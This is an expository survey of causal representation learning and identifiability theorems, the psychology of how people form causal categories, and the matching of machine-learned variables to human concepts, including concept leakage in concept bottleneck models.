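Comparing datasets tells us how distributions change, but we learn more if we can observe the same scene before and after an intervention. If $z_1$ drops from 2 to 0 while $z_2$ stays at 1, the variables rotated by 30° go from (1.23, 1.87) to (−0.5, 0.87), so both change. When the true variables have no arrows between them, we can rule out such mixtures by requiring that each intervention change only one variable.

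Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove a version of the identifiability result that allows hidden variables to affect one another. Each intervention replaces the mechanism of one variable and draws new noise for it, while all other noise terms keep their values. Variables affected by the target may also change. The learner is not told which variable was targeted.

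The theorem compares two causal models with the same number of real-valued variables. Each model has a faithful graph without loops and a smooth, invertible mixing function. Every intervention is perfect and targets at most one variable, and each variable has some chance of being the target. Under these conditions, the two models give the same distribution of before-and-after pairs if and only if one can be turned into the other by reordering the variables and transforming each one separately.

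Brehmer and colleagues illustrate equivalence with a row of stones. In one model, $z_i$ records whether the i-th stone from the front is standing. In the other, $z'_i$ records whether the i-th stone from the back has fallen. Suppose there are three stones, and someone topples the middle one, which knocks over the one behind it. The first model goes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0), and the second from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0). Every value and position has changed its label, but in both models someone intervened on the middle stone. A variable such as "the first two stones are in different states" is not available under either labelling. (The stones are only an illustration, since the theorem itself doesn't cover variables with two values.)

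### An algorithm for learning from pairs

Brehmer and colleagues first built a network that learned the variables and an explicit graph together. It worked on simple data but tended to get stuck on wrong graphs, because the variables and the graph depend on each other. Their second method uses no explicit graph during training, and its internal variables are the noise terms instead of the causal variables.

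For example, let $z_1 := e_1$ be the position of a robot arm and $z_2 := z_1 + e_2$ the brightness of a light. After an intervention, the method uses the noise values that would have produced the new scene without the intervention.

| | Arm $z_1$ | Light $z_2$ | Noise $e_1$ | Noise $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After moving the arm to 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| After setting the light to 4 instead | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

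Moving the arm changes both causal variables but only one noise value. In general, exactly the noise value of the targeted variable changes, so the target is easy to recognise. Training goes as follows:

1. **Encode both images.** An encoder network turns the image x into estimated noise values e, and the later image $\tilde x$ into $\tilde e$.
2. **Infer the intervention.** The method compares e with $\tilde e$. The more a noise value has changed, the more probability its variable gets of being the target I.
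3. **Hold the rest fixed.** For each possible target, the method forces all the other noise values to be the same before and after.
4. **Learn the causal relations.** A further network, the solution function $s_i$, converts the noise value of the targeted variable into the variable itself, $\tilde z_i = s_i(\tilde e_i;\, e_{\text{others}})$. The model assumes that the result is independent of all the earlier noise values, as it should be after a perfect intervention.
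5. **Reconstruct.** A decoder network turns e and $\tilde e$ back into the two images.

The hidden graph enters in the fourth step. If someone sets the light to 4, the light's new noise value is 3 when the arm is at 1 and 2 when the arm is at 2. The noise value therefore depends on the arm, although the new brightness doesn't. To remove this dependence, the network has to learn $s_2 = \tilde e_2 + e_1$, which encodes the arrow from the arm to the light.

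All the networks learn together by minimising the average of one loss:

$$-E\big[\log p(x\mid e) + \log p(\tilde x\mid \tilde e) + \log p(I) + \log p(e) + \log p(\tilde e\mid e, I) - \log q(I\mid x,\tilde x) - \log q(e,\tilde e\mid x,\tilde x, I)\big]$$

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction. The next three reward targets and noise values that are probable under the causal model, including the independence required in step 4. The last two penalize encoder estimates (q) that are more certain than the images justify. The researchers also add a term that penalizes assigning every intervention to the same few variables.

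After training, a standard causal discovery algorithm can find the graph from the learned variables and inferred targets. Alternatively, one can check which noise values each solution function depends on.

The researchers tested the method on simulated images of a robot arm and three connected lights. It recovered the correct graph and scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means each learned variable reflects one true factor. A similar method that assumed independent variables scored 0.34 and got five edges wrong. The causal method worked reliably with up to about ten variables on simple synthetic data. It had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

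### Several environments

Hospitals, countries or seasons may differ in several mechanisms at once, so we cannot assume that only one variable changes between them. With enough environments, the differences between their distributions can still be sufficient to identify the hidden variables.

Take two independent hidden variables, and let $q_i^u(z_i)$ be the difference in the log density of $z_i$ between environment u and a baseline. The log ratio for a whole image is then $q_1^u(z_1) + q_2^u(z_2)$. In a rival description with independent variables $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, the same quantity must split into a function of $\hat z_1$ plus a function of $\hat z_2$. Its mixed derivative is therefore zero:

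$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[(q_i^u)''\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_1}\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_2} + (q_i^u)'\,\frac{\partial^2 z_i}{\partial \hat z_1\,\partial \hat z_2}\right] = 0$$

The derivatives of q vary between environments, but the four quantities that describe how z depends on $\hat z$ don't. Each environment therefore gives one linear equation in four unknowns. Four sufficiently different environments and a baseline force all the unknowns to be zero, which means that each $z_i$ depends on only one $\hat z$. Environments that change only the means of normal variables aren't sufficiently different, because every $q''$ is then zero and the rotated variables pass in every environment.

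Ng and colleagues allow arrows between the variables, and don't require the changes to be perfect interventions or to affect one variable at a time. They assume that each variable equals some function of its causes plus normal noise. The log density is then quadratic in any variable that has no effects, and its second derivative with respect to that variable does not depend on the value of any variable. This can reveal which variable comes last, and so the direction of the arrows. For two variables joined by an arrow, their conditions require at least eight environments.

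They recover the full graph, but each variable may still be mixed with its "surrounding parents", meaning direct causes that also directly cause everything the variable causes. In the weather-station model, temperature has no effects, so altitude counts as a surrounding parent. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether a learned variable is temperature or a mixture of temperature and altitude, such as the anomaly. It allows some redescriptions like those of the two particles by Spirtes, who is also a co-author of this paper.

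### Several views and sparse measurements

Two sensors often measure overlapping parts of the same situation. Suppose a camera records an object's position and colour while a depth sensor records its position and shape. We can train one encoder for each sensor and require their outputs to agree at every moment. If the camera encoder's output depended on colour, it would sometimes disagree with the output of the depth encoder, which has no information about colour. The encoders could agree trivially by always returning zero, so training must also require them to keep as much information as possible. These requirements recover position as a block, meaning that the outputs determine the object's position but may mix its coordinates.

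More views can break up the blocks. If three sensors measure (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c), each pair of sensors shares exactly one variable. The overlaps then identify all three variables separately.

Sparsity can identify the hidden variables even from a single set of measurements, if each measurement depends on only a few of them. Suppose $x_1 = 2z_1$, $x_2 = 2z_2$ and $x_3 = z_1 + z_2$, which gives four arrows from the hidden variables to the measurements. After a rotation by 30°, $x_1 = 1.73w_1 + w_2$, and the other two measurements also depend on both variables, which makes six arrows. If we know that the true pattern is sparse enough, we can reject the rotation.

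*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* has a requirement of this kind for discrete hidden variables. In its strict form, each hidden cause must have at least two measured items that depend on it alone. According to the paper, this is easier to satisfy with many items. Sparse measurement is a different assumption from a sparse causal graph. For example, someone may know that a test question requires only one skill without knowing how the skills influence each other.

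### Invariance

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, argue that many of these methods use the same idea, that some property of certain hidden variables stays the same across a known group of observations or datasets. For before-and-after pairs and multiple views, that property is the variables' values. For environments, it may be a distribution.

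Besides smoothness, the paper's general theorem requires the learned variables to preserve the known invariance and keep all the information about the hidden variables the invariance applies to. If mixing in any other variable would break the invariance, these requirements identify the invariant variables as a block. Several invariances together identify several blocks, and a block with one member is a fully separated variable. The paper derives 31 earlier results as special cases. It also shows that a hidden variable covered by no invariance is generally not identifiable, so a method cannot be expected to generalise to interventions on variables that were never intervened on in training.

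Invariance can identify the variables even when it doesn't come from an intervention or anything else causal. Finding the arrows between the variables requires more, such as perfect interventions or a restriction on the form of the mechanisms. The theorems about interventions cover both tasks together.

They also claim a new result, that one imperfect intervention on each variable identifies the variables element by element if we know the causal order of the targets. The weather stations seem to be a counterexample to this result as stated. Suppose one experiment changes the distribution of altitudes and another changes only how much the noise U varies. Altitude and the anomaly then satisfy all the invariances that the proof uses, just as altitude and temperature do. The general theorem excludes such cases by assuming that mixing in another variable would break the invariance, but that assumption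 is false here. Ng and colleagues more cautiously claim recovery only up to surrounding parents.

### Fewer experiments and weaker goals

If every intervention targets one variable, the number of experiments must grow in proportion to the number of hidden variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that far fewer experiments are enough if each one targets many variables, even when the targets are unknown. Their model assumes that the causal relations and the mixing are both linear.

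The theorem requires that for any two variables, some experiment targets the first without the second and another targets the second without the first. Each variable then has its own pattern of experiments. For example, if each variable is targeted in exactly three of six experiments, there are 20 possible patterns, so six experiments can distinguish 20 variables. The number of experiments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. No method could improve on that rate in general, even if it observed all the variables and knew which ones each experiment targeted. The theorem also requires two noise conditions that affect each variable in a different proportion, and data collected without interventions.

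Other work removes different assumptions. *Learning Nonparametric Latent Causal Graphs with Unknown Interventions* shows that the graph can be recovered with at most one intervention per hidden variable, even when the number of hidden variables is unknown. Varici et al. (2023), in *Score-Based Causal Representation Learning from Interventions*, show that data collected without interventions can replace some faithfulness assumptions.

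A weaker goal is to separate only the hidden variables that need to be kept apart for a particular purpose. In *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, Li, Pan and Bareinboim imagine clinicians who have brain recordings from epilepsy patients in several hospitals. Sleep and drug treatment both influence the recordings, and a patient's social and economic situation influences both sleep and treatment. The clinicians want to know how the drugs change the recordings, so they need a variable for treatment that isn't mixed with sleep, though they may not mind if it is mixed with something else. Given the causal graph and the available datasets, an algorithm works out which variables can be separated from which others. The clinicians have to supply the graph, and the separations they need depend on their purpose.

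### Does identifiability refute the claim that no variables are uniquely correct?

Spirtes and Eberhardt argued that causal theory doesn't single out one set of variables. The identifiability theorems are compatible with this argument, although they seem to single out one set when there are suitable interventions. They assume that a true set of variables exists and that the interventions act on its members in a specified way, usually one at a time.

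In the greenhouse example, the experiments set the temperature independently of altitude, so the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues would select altitude and temperature. Suppose instead that a machine at each station could set the anomaly, heating or cooling the air by an amount that didn't depend on altitude. This would be a perfect intervention on the anomaly but not on temperature, which would still fall by 6 degrees per kilometre. The same theorem would now select altitude and the anomaly, although the stations, the air and the images would be the same. (Even among the equivalent solutions, Jørgensen and colleagues add, it is arbitrary which one we call the truth.)

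So part of the uniqueness comes from the assumption. The theorems cover only redescriptions of the system in which the experiments count as interventions of the required kind, and they show that there is just one such redescription, up to harmless changes. This is still a substantial result, since it wasn't obvious that such a weak requirement would exclude every mixture.

Defenders can reply that which interventions are available is a fact about the world. For example, whether a greenhouse can hold its temperature at any altitude doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe causal variables as the ones on which interventions are defined. Brehmer and colleagues, who cite Eberhardt's paper, mention the similar view that causal variables are the aspects of a system that people can intervene on, and ask whether the effects of interventions are enough to determine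 them.

I think this reply is right about the actions, but an action doesn't come with a label saying that it changes only one variable.

That is a further claim, and data can sometimes refute it. In the two-particle example, people could produce three pairs of datasets by moving the first particle, the second particle or the whole tray. Each pair would have one dataset for a move of 3 units and one for a move of 6. If each pair consisted of two perfect interventions on a single variable, the ratio of probabilities within each pair would depend on one learned variable. But the three ratios depend on $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_1 + P_2$ respectively. With only two learned variables, two of the ratios would have to depend on the same one, which is impossible because none of these quantities determines another. So no description in two variables makes all three actions single-variable interventions.

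Anyone who can take all three actions therefore has to say which of them change one variable and which change several, or use a theorem that allows an action to change several. Someone who can see the tray may be able to tell from knowing the equipment, but, as Spirtes objected, people often don't know whether a drug changes one variable or several.

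## How people form concepts and causal beliefs together

Even if experiments identify the hidden variables, people may not recognise them. People form some of their concepts while working out what causes what, and those concepts then affect which causes they notice. Researchers who want recognisable variables nevertheless often treat people's concepts as a fixed target.

*Categories and causality* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2006) illustrates the second point with a small example. Suppose an effect always follows events A and C and never follows B or D. Someone who groups A with B and C with D will see the effect half the time in each group and find no causal regularity. If they group A with C and B with D instead, they will find a law without exceptions.

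### How general a cause should be

Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, propose that people describe a cause at the level of generality where it makes the largest difference to the probability of the effect. For a candidate cause c and an effect e, with other causes held constant, this difference is the contrast

$$\Delta P_c = P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)$$

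Yablo's pigeon pecks only at red things. If it is offered 20 scarlet chips, 20 crimson, 20 orange and 40 blue, "red" has a contrast of 1 − 0 = 1. "Scarlet" has a contrast of 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, because the pigeon also pecks at the crimson chips. "Warm-coloured" has a contrast of 40/60 − 0 = 0.67, because the pigeon ignores the orange ones. The criterion therefore selects "red", as proportionality does. But unlike grouping states by their effects, the criterion depends on how common each shade is. With only one crimson chip, "scarlet" would have a contrast of 0.98, almost as high as that of "red".

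On this account, people start with an effect in mind, such as pecking or lung cancer, and decide in a single step what the possible cause is and whether it causes that effect.

Lien and Cheng tested the idea on 96 students, who imagined applying for a job as a gardener's assistant. They saw how many plants out of ten bloomed after the gardener fed them each of 46 substances, and how many bloomed without any. The substances appeared as coloured shapes. For half of the students, cool colours made the plants bloom and warm ones didn't. For the other half, shapes without rotational symmetry made them bloom and symmetrical ones didn't. The contrast was largest at this fairly abstract level:

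| Level of description | Contrast, colour group | Contrast, shape group |
|---|---|---|
| One shade, or one variant of a shape | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| One colour, or one type of shape | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Warm or cool, or symmetrical or not | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Any substance at all | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The students then sorted substances by what causes blooming. They could group a new warm-coloured, asymmetrical substance with one that matched its colour or one that matched its shape. When both matches were exact, 73% of the colour group sorted by colour and 88% of the shape group sorted by shape.

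It was harder to show that students had learned the abstract level. The researchers tested this with a new warm colour, so that one option matched only in being warm, while the other had exactly the same shape. In the colour group, 56% still sorted by colour, compared with 2% of the shape group. In the reverse test, with a new asymmetrical shape, 69% of the shape group sorted by shape, compared with 6% of the colour group. In a second experiment with 56 students, 88% of the colour group sorted by colour and 55% of the shape group sorted by shape in the same two tests. So many people found the most predictive level, but a large minority didn't.

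Students weren't simply choosing the feature that most often accompanied blooming, which would have led both groups to sort by shape. In both groups, plants bloomed 80% of the time with asymmetrical substances and 20% of the time with warm ones. The researchers could match these rates because very few of the substances students learned about were both warm and asymmetrical. The abstract categories also weren't obvious from the pictures. When 20 other students sorted the pictures by similarity, none separated warm from cool or symmetrical from asymmetrical on the first attempt.

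The categories also affected what students believed about a new cause. A friend abroad had fed plants a new warm, asymmetrical substance, and four out of five bloomed. The data could not show whether the substance or the foreign garden was responsible, and students relied on their categories to decide. The shape group was confident that most plants would also bloom if fed the substance in the gardener's own yard, while the colour group's average answers were mostly close to "no idea". This comparison includes only students who had sorted the substance by the intended feature, so it shows what people infer once they have the category.

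### Keeping old categories

Waldmann and Hagmayer found that people often don't regroup things to predict a new effect, even when different categories would predict it better. In their first experiment, 32 students learned to sort 16 pictures of invented viruses into "hemovedic" and "allovedic". The viruses varied in brightness, size, number of corners and number of surface molecules. For one group of students, a virus was hemovedic if it had at least two of four listed features, and for the other group, at least three.

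Everyone then saw the same 14 viruses, half of which caused a swelling of the spleen. The researchers didn't mention the categories while showing them. The two groups had learned different labels only for the six viruses with exactly two of the features. The first group had learned to put these six in a category where seven of the nine viruses shown caused the swelling, and the second group in a category where only two of nine did. Students then rated how likely each virus was to cause the swelling, on a scale from 0 to 100. For these six viruses, the first group's ratings averaged 66 and the second group's averaged 46. The groups' ratings of the other viruses hardly differed. If students had relied on the categories alone, the averages for the six would have been about 78 and 22, so the categories influenced their ratings but didn't fully determine them.

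To test whether the training had changed how the viruses looked to the students, Waldmann and Hagmayer gave another 48 students the same training, but told half of them that the rule for sorting viruses into "pile A" and "pile B" had been chosen by rolling a die. These students gave the six viruses average ratings of 42 and 46, so the piles made no clear difference. The students who believed that scientists had discovered the categories gave ratings of 55 and 41. The students with the arbitrary piles had noticed which pile was more likely to cause the swelling, but they didn't use this in their predictions.

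In a third experiment, students learned categories based on either size or brightness, and then learned either which viruses caused the swelling or which pictures people liked. Some viruses were likely to have the effect according to one set of categories and unlikely according to the other. For the swelling, students gave these viruses an average rating of about 60 when their own category predicted the effect and 42 when it didn't. For liking, the averages were 49 and 53. People apparently carry a category into a new causal task only if they think it could produce the new effect.

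Size and brightness together predicted the swelling better than either did alone, so students who kept their old category gave up some accuracy. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that people accept the lower accuracy to avoid a separate set of categories for every effect. But, as the two acknowledge, the better rule was also harder to learn, so we can't tell from this experiment how much people value having fewer categories.

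The results are compatible with those of Lien and Cheng, whose students had no earlier categories for the substances. *The tight coupling between category and causal learning*, a later study by Waldmann, Meder and colleagues, also found that people form categories during causal learning without being told which items belong together. People seem to create predictive categories when they have none, and then reuse them.

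### Learning categories and causes at once

Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning to Learn Causal Models*, describe how a learner could find categories and causal relations together. In their main example, the learner wants to know which blood-pressure drugs give which people headaches. With six people and nine drugs, there are 54 possible causal relations. Alice has taken one drug ten times and had a headache seven times, but the learner may have seen other combinations only once or never.

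The learner's "causal schema" sorts people and drugs into categories and specifies how each category of drug affects each category of person. For example, one kind of person might get headaches from alpha blockers, and another kind from beta blockers. If Alice gets headaches from one alpha blocker, she will probably get them from another.

Let V be the observed events, W the causal models for individual combinations, $\bar W$ the causal models for categories, and z the assignment of people and drugs to categories. The method looks for the combination with the highest probability given the events:

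$$P(z,\bar W,W \mid V) \;\propto\; P(V \mid W)\;P(W \mid \bar W,z)\;P(\bar W \mid z)\;P(z)$$

The factors, from right to left, have the following roles:

1. **Few categories.** P(z) allows any grouping but gives higher probability to groupings with fewer categories.
2. **Strong causes.** $P(\bar W \mid z)$ favours categories whose causes are strong, and effects that rarely occur without them.
3. **Similar members.** $P(W \mid \bar W, z)$ makes members of a category behave similarly, though not identically.
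4. **Fit.** $P(V \mid W)$ rewards individual causal models that make the observed events probable. If headaches occur with probability b without a drug and the drug has strength s, the probability with the drug is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − s). For b = 0.2 and s = 0.9, this is 0.92.

The learner can't do the grouping first and the causal learning afterwards, because the evidence that two drugs belong together includes their effects.

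The experiments used a machine that sometimes lit up when someone put a block inside and pressed a button. The blocks in each condition looked identical, so people could tell them apart only by their effect on the machine. Suppose, to simplify, that half the blocks never activate the machine and the other half do so 50% of the time. A new block that works on its first trial must be one of the 50% blocks, so the best estimate of its success rate is 50%, although its own record is 100%. If it fails on its first trial, the chance that it is a block that never works rises to two thirds, and its expected success rate falls to about 17%.

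Twenty-four people saw blocks of roughly these two kinds. They thought a new block was more likely to have a success rate near zero or near one half than a rate in between, and after a single success they favoured one half. When the two kinds had success rates of about 10% and 90%, the model separated them, but people's answers did not show that they had done the same. Kemp and colleagues attribute this to too little evidence, and report that people did form categories from probabilistic effects in a later experiment.

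People also need to notice when a new object belongs to no existing category. In a second experiment with 16 people, a new block activated the machine on six of seven trials. People raised their estimates of the new block's chance of activating the machine faster if the earlier blocks had never activated it than if they had done so about 10% of the time. A simple association between blocks and activation would predict the opposite, since the machine had activated more often in the second case. Kemp and colleagues show that two simpler models also fail. One uses only the new block's record, so after a single activation it predicts that the block will always activate the machine. The other treats every new block as a copy of an earlier one, so it cannot add a new category.

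The model does less than causal representation learning aims to do, because it starts with people, drugs and headaches already separated instead of raw data. It also assumes that there are categories to find. The categories it finds depend on which effect is being studied. The drugs fall into three categories in the headache example, but one category might be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the drugs lower blood pressure.

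### How far people share concepts

We might expect people with different experience to form different categories, even when they use the same words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the versions of some common concepts. They recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each person one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. Each person answered the same 36 questions twice, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

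The researchers then grouped people who gave similar answers. They used a statistical method that was biased toward fewer groups and accounted for inconsistency in each person's answers, so that carelessness wouldn't be counted as a different concept. They found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 versions of each politician concept.

To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species. If a sample of n people contains S versions, of which $f_1$ occur in only one person and $f_2$ in exactly two, the basic estimate is

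$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose 90 people hold 10 versions, with four versions held by one person each and two held by two people each. The estimated total is then about 14, because many versions with a single holder suggest that a larger sample would turn up more. With a further correction, the method gave estimates of up to about 50 versions in the population.

The large number of versions matters because there was no single version that nearly everyone held. The chance that two random people shared a version was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

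People were also poor at judging how many others agreed with them. They guessed that about two thirds would give the same answer, and this guess barely changed whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. The guesses for answers that almost nobody else gave may be misleading, because such an answer is sometimes a slip, and the person may have been guessing about the answer they meant to give. Slips are less likely to explain the overestimates for answers that a third of people gave.

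In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people whether words such as "smart" or "graceful" applied to the same animals and politicians. They found about as many versions of each concept as in the first experiment. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Some of them may have differed in what they meant by "graceful" rather than in how they thought of seals.

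The number of versions of a concept depends on what counts as a different version. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about which birds are finches. Asking more questions might also reveal more versions. However, *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on a study by Hebart and colleagues, describes their finding that different people represent objects in terms of the same few meaningful dimensions. Both findings could be right if people use similar dimensions but weight them differently.

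Training can add to the differences between people's concepts. Marti and colleagues cite research showing that philosophers understand "knowledge" differently from other people. One person can also group the same things in several ways. Waldmann and Hagmayer mention research showing that people classify food both by type, such as drinks, and by occasion, such as breakfast, depending on their goals.

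### Whose concepts, and when

A developer who wants variables that match how users think therefore has to decide which users and which task they should fit. Averaging users' answers doesn't avoid this choice. Marti and colleagues cite Tucker and Messick's 1963 warning that the "average person" in such data may not resemble any actual participant.

People's concepts also change as they learn. In the virus experiments, a single session with invented names changed students' later predictions. A system that gives its variables scientific-sounding names could influence its users in the same way. If researchers then measured how well the variables matched the users' concepts, part of the match would come from what the system had taught those users.

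Matching a person's variable closely may not be desirable if that variable is a poor one. For the first group of students, the hemovedic viruses in the causal task included seven that always caused the swelling and two that never did. "Infect the animal with a hemovedic virus" is therefore an ambiguous intervention, like setting total cholesterol. A system that copied the students' category would copy this defect. Students who thought a die roll had determined their categories were more willing to abandon them, so it may help to tell people when a category is only a convenience.

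## What it means for a learned variable to match a person's concept

Suppose a network learns variables from pictures of simple shapes, and someone labels one of them "size" because it seems to follow the size of the shape. Other people who read the label will expect the variable to behave as size does. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) define when this expectation is justified, and they call such a match between variable and concept "alignment".

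### A game with knobs

The framework has three sets of variables. The factors G are whatever in the world produced the picture. The machine computes its variables M from the picture, and a person looking at the same picture describes it with concepts H. These concepts can differ from G. For example, a colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish two wavelengths of light that both helped to produce the picture.

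A person could work out what to call each of the machine's variables by using a set of knobs, each controlling one factor, and a display showing the variables. If turning the knob for size changes one variable, and no other knob changes it, the person can call that variable "size". Turning a knob is an intervention, so this is stronger evidence than noticing that the variable tends to be high in pictures of large shapes.

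The definition starts with a simple case in which some of the factors are already concepts that the person understands, and changing one doesn't affect the others. A machine variable $M_j$ is aligned if we can write it as

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big)$$

Here π(j) picks out the factor that $M_j$ answers to, and $N_j$ is independent noise. There are two conditions:

1. **One factor.** As long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $M_j$ doesn't change when someone forcibly changes the other factors.
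2. **One direction.** As $G_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $M_j$ always rises or always falls.

Each concept needs at least one machine variable but can have several, such as the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The conditions apply only to the variables that are meant to be understandable. The same definition works with the person's concepts H in place of G.

### Why disentanglement isn't enough

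The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Three variables that depend only on a shape's size, which can take five values, illustrate what the second condition adds.

| Size | Variable a | Variable b | Variable c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

All three are disentangled, but only the first is aligned. Variable b is the distance from a medium size, so it can't distinguish the smallest shapes from the largest. Variable c loses no information, so someone with the table could decode it. But a person who turns the knob from 2 to 3 sees the variable jump from 1 to 5, and can't guess its value at 4.

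Some identifiability theorems guarantee the second condition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recover each hidden variable up to a smooth, invertible function of a single real number, and such a function either always rises or always falls. So if the hidden variable is the person's concept, the recovered variable is aligned with it. This isn't guaranteed for variables with a few separate values, because an invertible function can change the order of those values, as in column c.

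The second condition can also be too strict. Hue runs in a circle, so one person might measure it in degrees from red and another in degrees from yellow. At some points on the circle, one scale drops back to zero while the other keeps rising, yet anyone could learn to convert between them. Marconato and colleagues describe the condition as a conservative guarantee that a person could transfer the name, and they allow the condition to vary with the application.

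Alignment makes it easier to name the machine's variables. Suppose a person has ten yes-or-no concepts. If the machine's variables are aligned with them, changing each concept once reveals the variable that matches it, so ten interventions are enough. If the machine's variables contain the same information in a scrambled form, matching them to the concepts could take up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, labelled examples.

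Measuring alignment is harder. One method fits a linear formula that predicts the concepts from the machine variables, then checks whether each variable helps predict only one concept. Passing this test implies both conditions, but the test misses aligned variables whose relation to the concept is curved. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the conditions separately, by measuring how much a variable changes when someone changes the wrong factors, and whether larger changes in the right factor produce larger changes in the variable.

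### Concept leakage

A variable can predict its own concept accurately and still contain information about something else, which is called concept leakage. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) tested for it in *GlanceNets* with dSprites, a collection of small black-and-white images of simple shapes.

Researchers trained a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. The training images varied in shape, size and rotation, and every image had correct labels for all three. Position hardly varied, because every shape was near the centre. The researchers then moved the shapes around and tried to predict, from the variables for shape, size and rotation, whether a shape was close to a particular point. Those three properties give no information about position, so a predictor that used only them would do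 no better than guessing.

On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is always being right, the predictor scored 80%, meaning it was right about nine times in ten. The variables had the right names and contained a lot of information about position. In a similar test, variables trained to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5 helped to sort the other digits into even and odd, with a score of about 28%.

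More labels for shape and size wouldn't have solved the problem, because position hardly varied during training and so nothing discouraged the variables from responding to it. The researchers' own model, GlanceNet, deals with this by detecting and rejecting unfamiliar images. In the digit test it rejected about 85% of the images and scored only about 2%. But rejected images got random labels, so the low score doesn't show that the variables were free of leakage. Without the rejection step, GlanceNet scored around 30% on digits and 98% on shapes, so it leaked slightly more than the ordinary model on digits and much more on shapes.

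Leakage can also occur on familiar data. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so these concepts should not help. But if the model gives the probability of fur as 0.97 for cats and 0.93 for dogs, a predictor can separate them perfectly. Some researchers blame continuous values for yes-or-no concepts, and rounding both numbers to "yes" would remove the information. Marconato and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is a lack of alignment, because a variable that depended only on fur would have no extra information to leak.

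*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ provide about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c provide:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

H measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. If cats and dogs are equally common and all have fur and tails, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Predicted concepts that separate the animals perfectly leave none, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the predicted concepts allowed only 90% accuracy, with equal errors for cats and dogs, about 0.47 bits would remain and the leakage would be about 0.53 bits.

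A variable can predict its concept accurately and still contain other information. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), the variable for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to classify a person as male. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes between sufficiency and minimality. A variable is sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal if it keeps no other information. Accuracy is evidence that a variable is sufficient, but little evidence that it is minimal.

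Leakage scores can mislead too. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored close to zero, but only because it computed its answer directly from the image, bypassing its concepts. A good score on one task also doesn't rule out leakage on another. If the "size" variable also recorded a shape's height in the picture, a test involving only left and right could miss it. Marconato and colleagues prove that variables with no information about the other factors have zero leakage. They also argue that zero leakage implies the variables have no such information, but the inequality they cite runs the other way.

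### Concepts in blocks

Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to blocks of concepts, such as the two coordinates of a shape's position. As with identifiability in blocks, the machine may mix concepts within a block but not across blocks. The mixing must be invertible on average and simple enough for the person to follow.

The last requirement makes part of the definition depend on psychology rather than mathematics. The 30° rotation that makes hidden variables hard to identify turns horizontal and vertical position into a tilted pair of axes, which most people can understand. If the variables are instead the shape of someone's nose and the colour of the sky, the same formula produces two variables that nobody could name. Even for position alone, an invertible map that bends straight lines into curves may be too hard to follow. Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies to find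 out which transformations people can follow.

### Concepts that cause one another

The game becomes more complicated when one concept affects another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob moves the machine's variables for both temperature and colour. A person can still separate them by holding the colour fixed while turning the temperature knob, so that only the temperature variables move.

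So far, the person changes something in the world and the machine responds to the new picture. But the machine may also have a causal model of its own variables and use it to predict what will happen. Suppose its variables for temperature and colour are perfectly aligned, but its causal model has no arrow between them. The model then predicts that heating the metal will raise its temperature and leave its colour the same, whereas the person expects the metal to glow.

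The names are right in this example, but the machine's causal model is wrong. Marconato and colleagues therefore also require that model to be a causal abstraction of the person's. Both requirements are needed, because ordinary causal abstraction doesn't require that a person can follow the translation.

### Identified variables without names, and names without hidden factors

Moran and Aragam argue that identifiability is not enough for interpretability. Their example is principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The results are well defined but often hard to interpret. Suppose that height and exam marks, each scaled to have variance 1, have a correlation of 0.2 among some group of pupils. The first component is then proportional to height plus exam mark, and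 the second to height minus exam mark. Because their variances differ (1.2 and 0.8), the data determine both components apart from their signs and scales, but neither is a quantity that people use.

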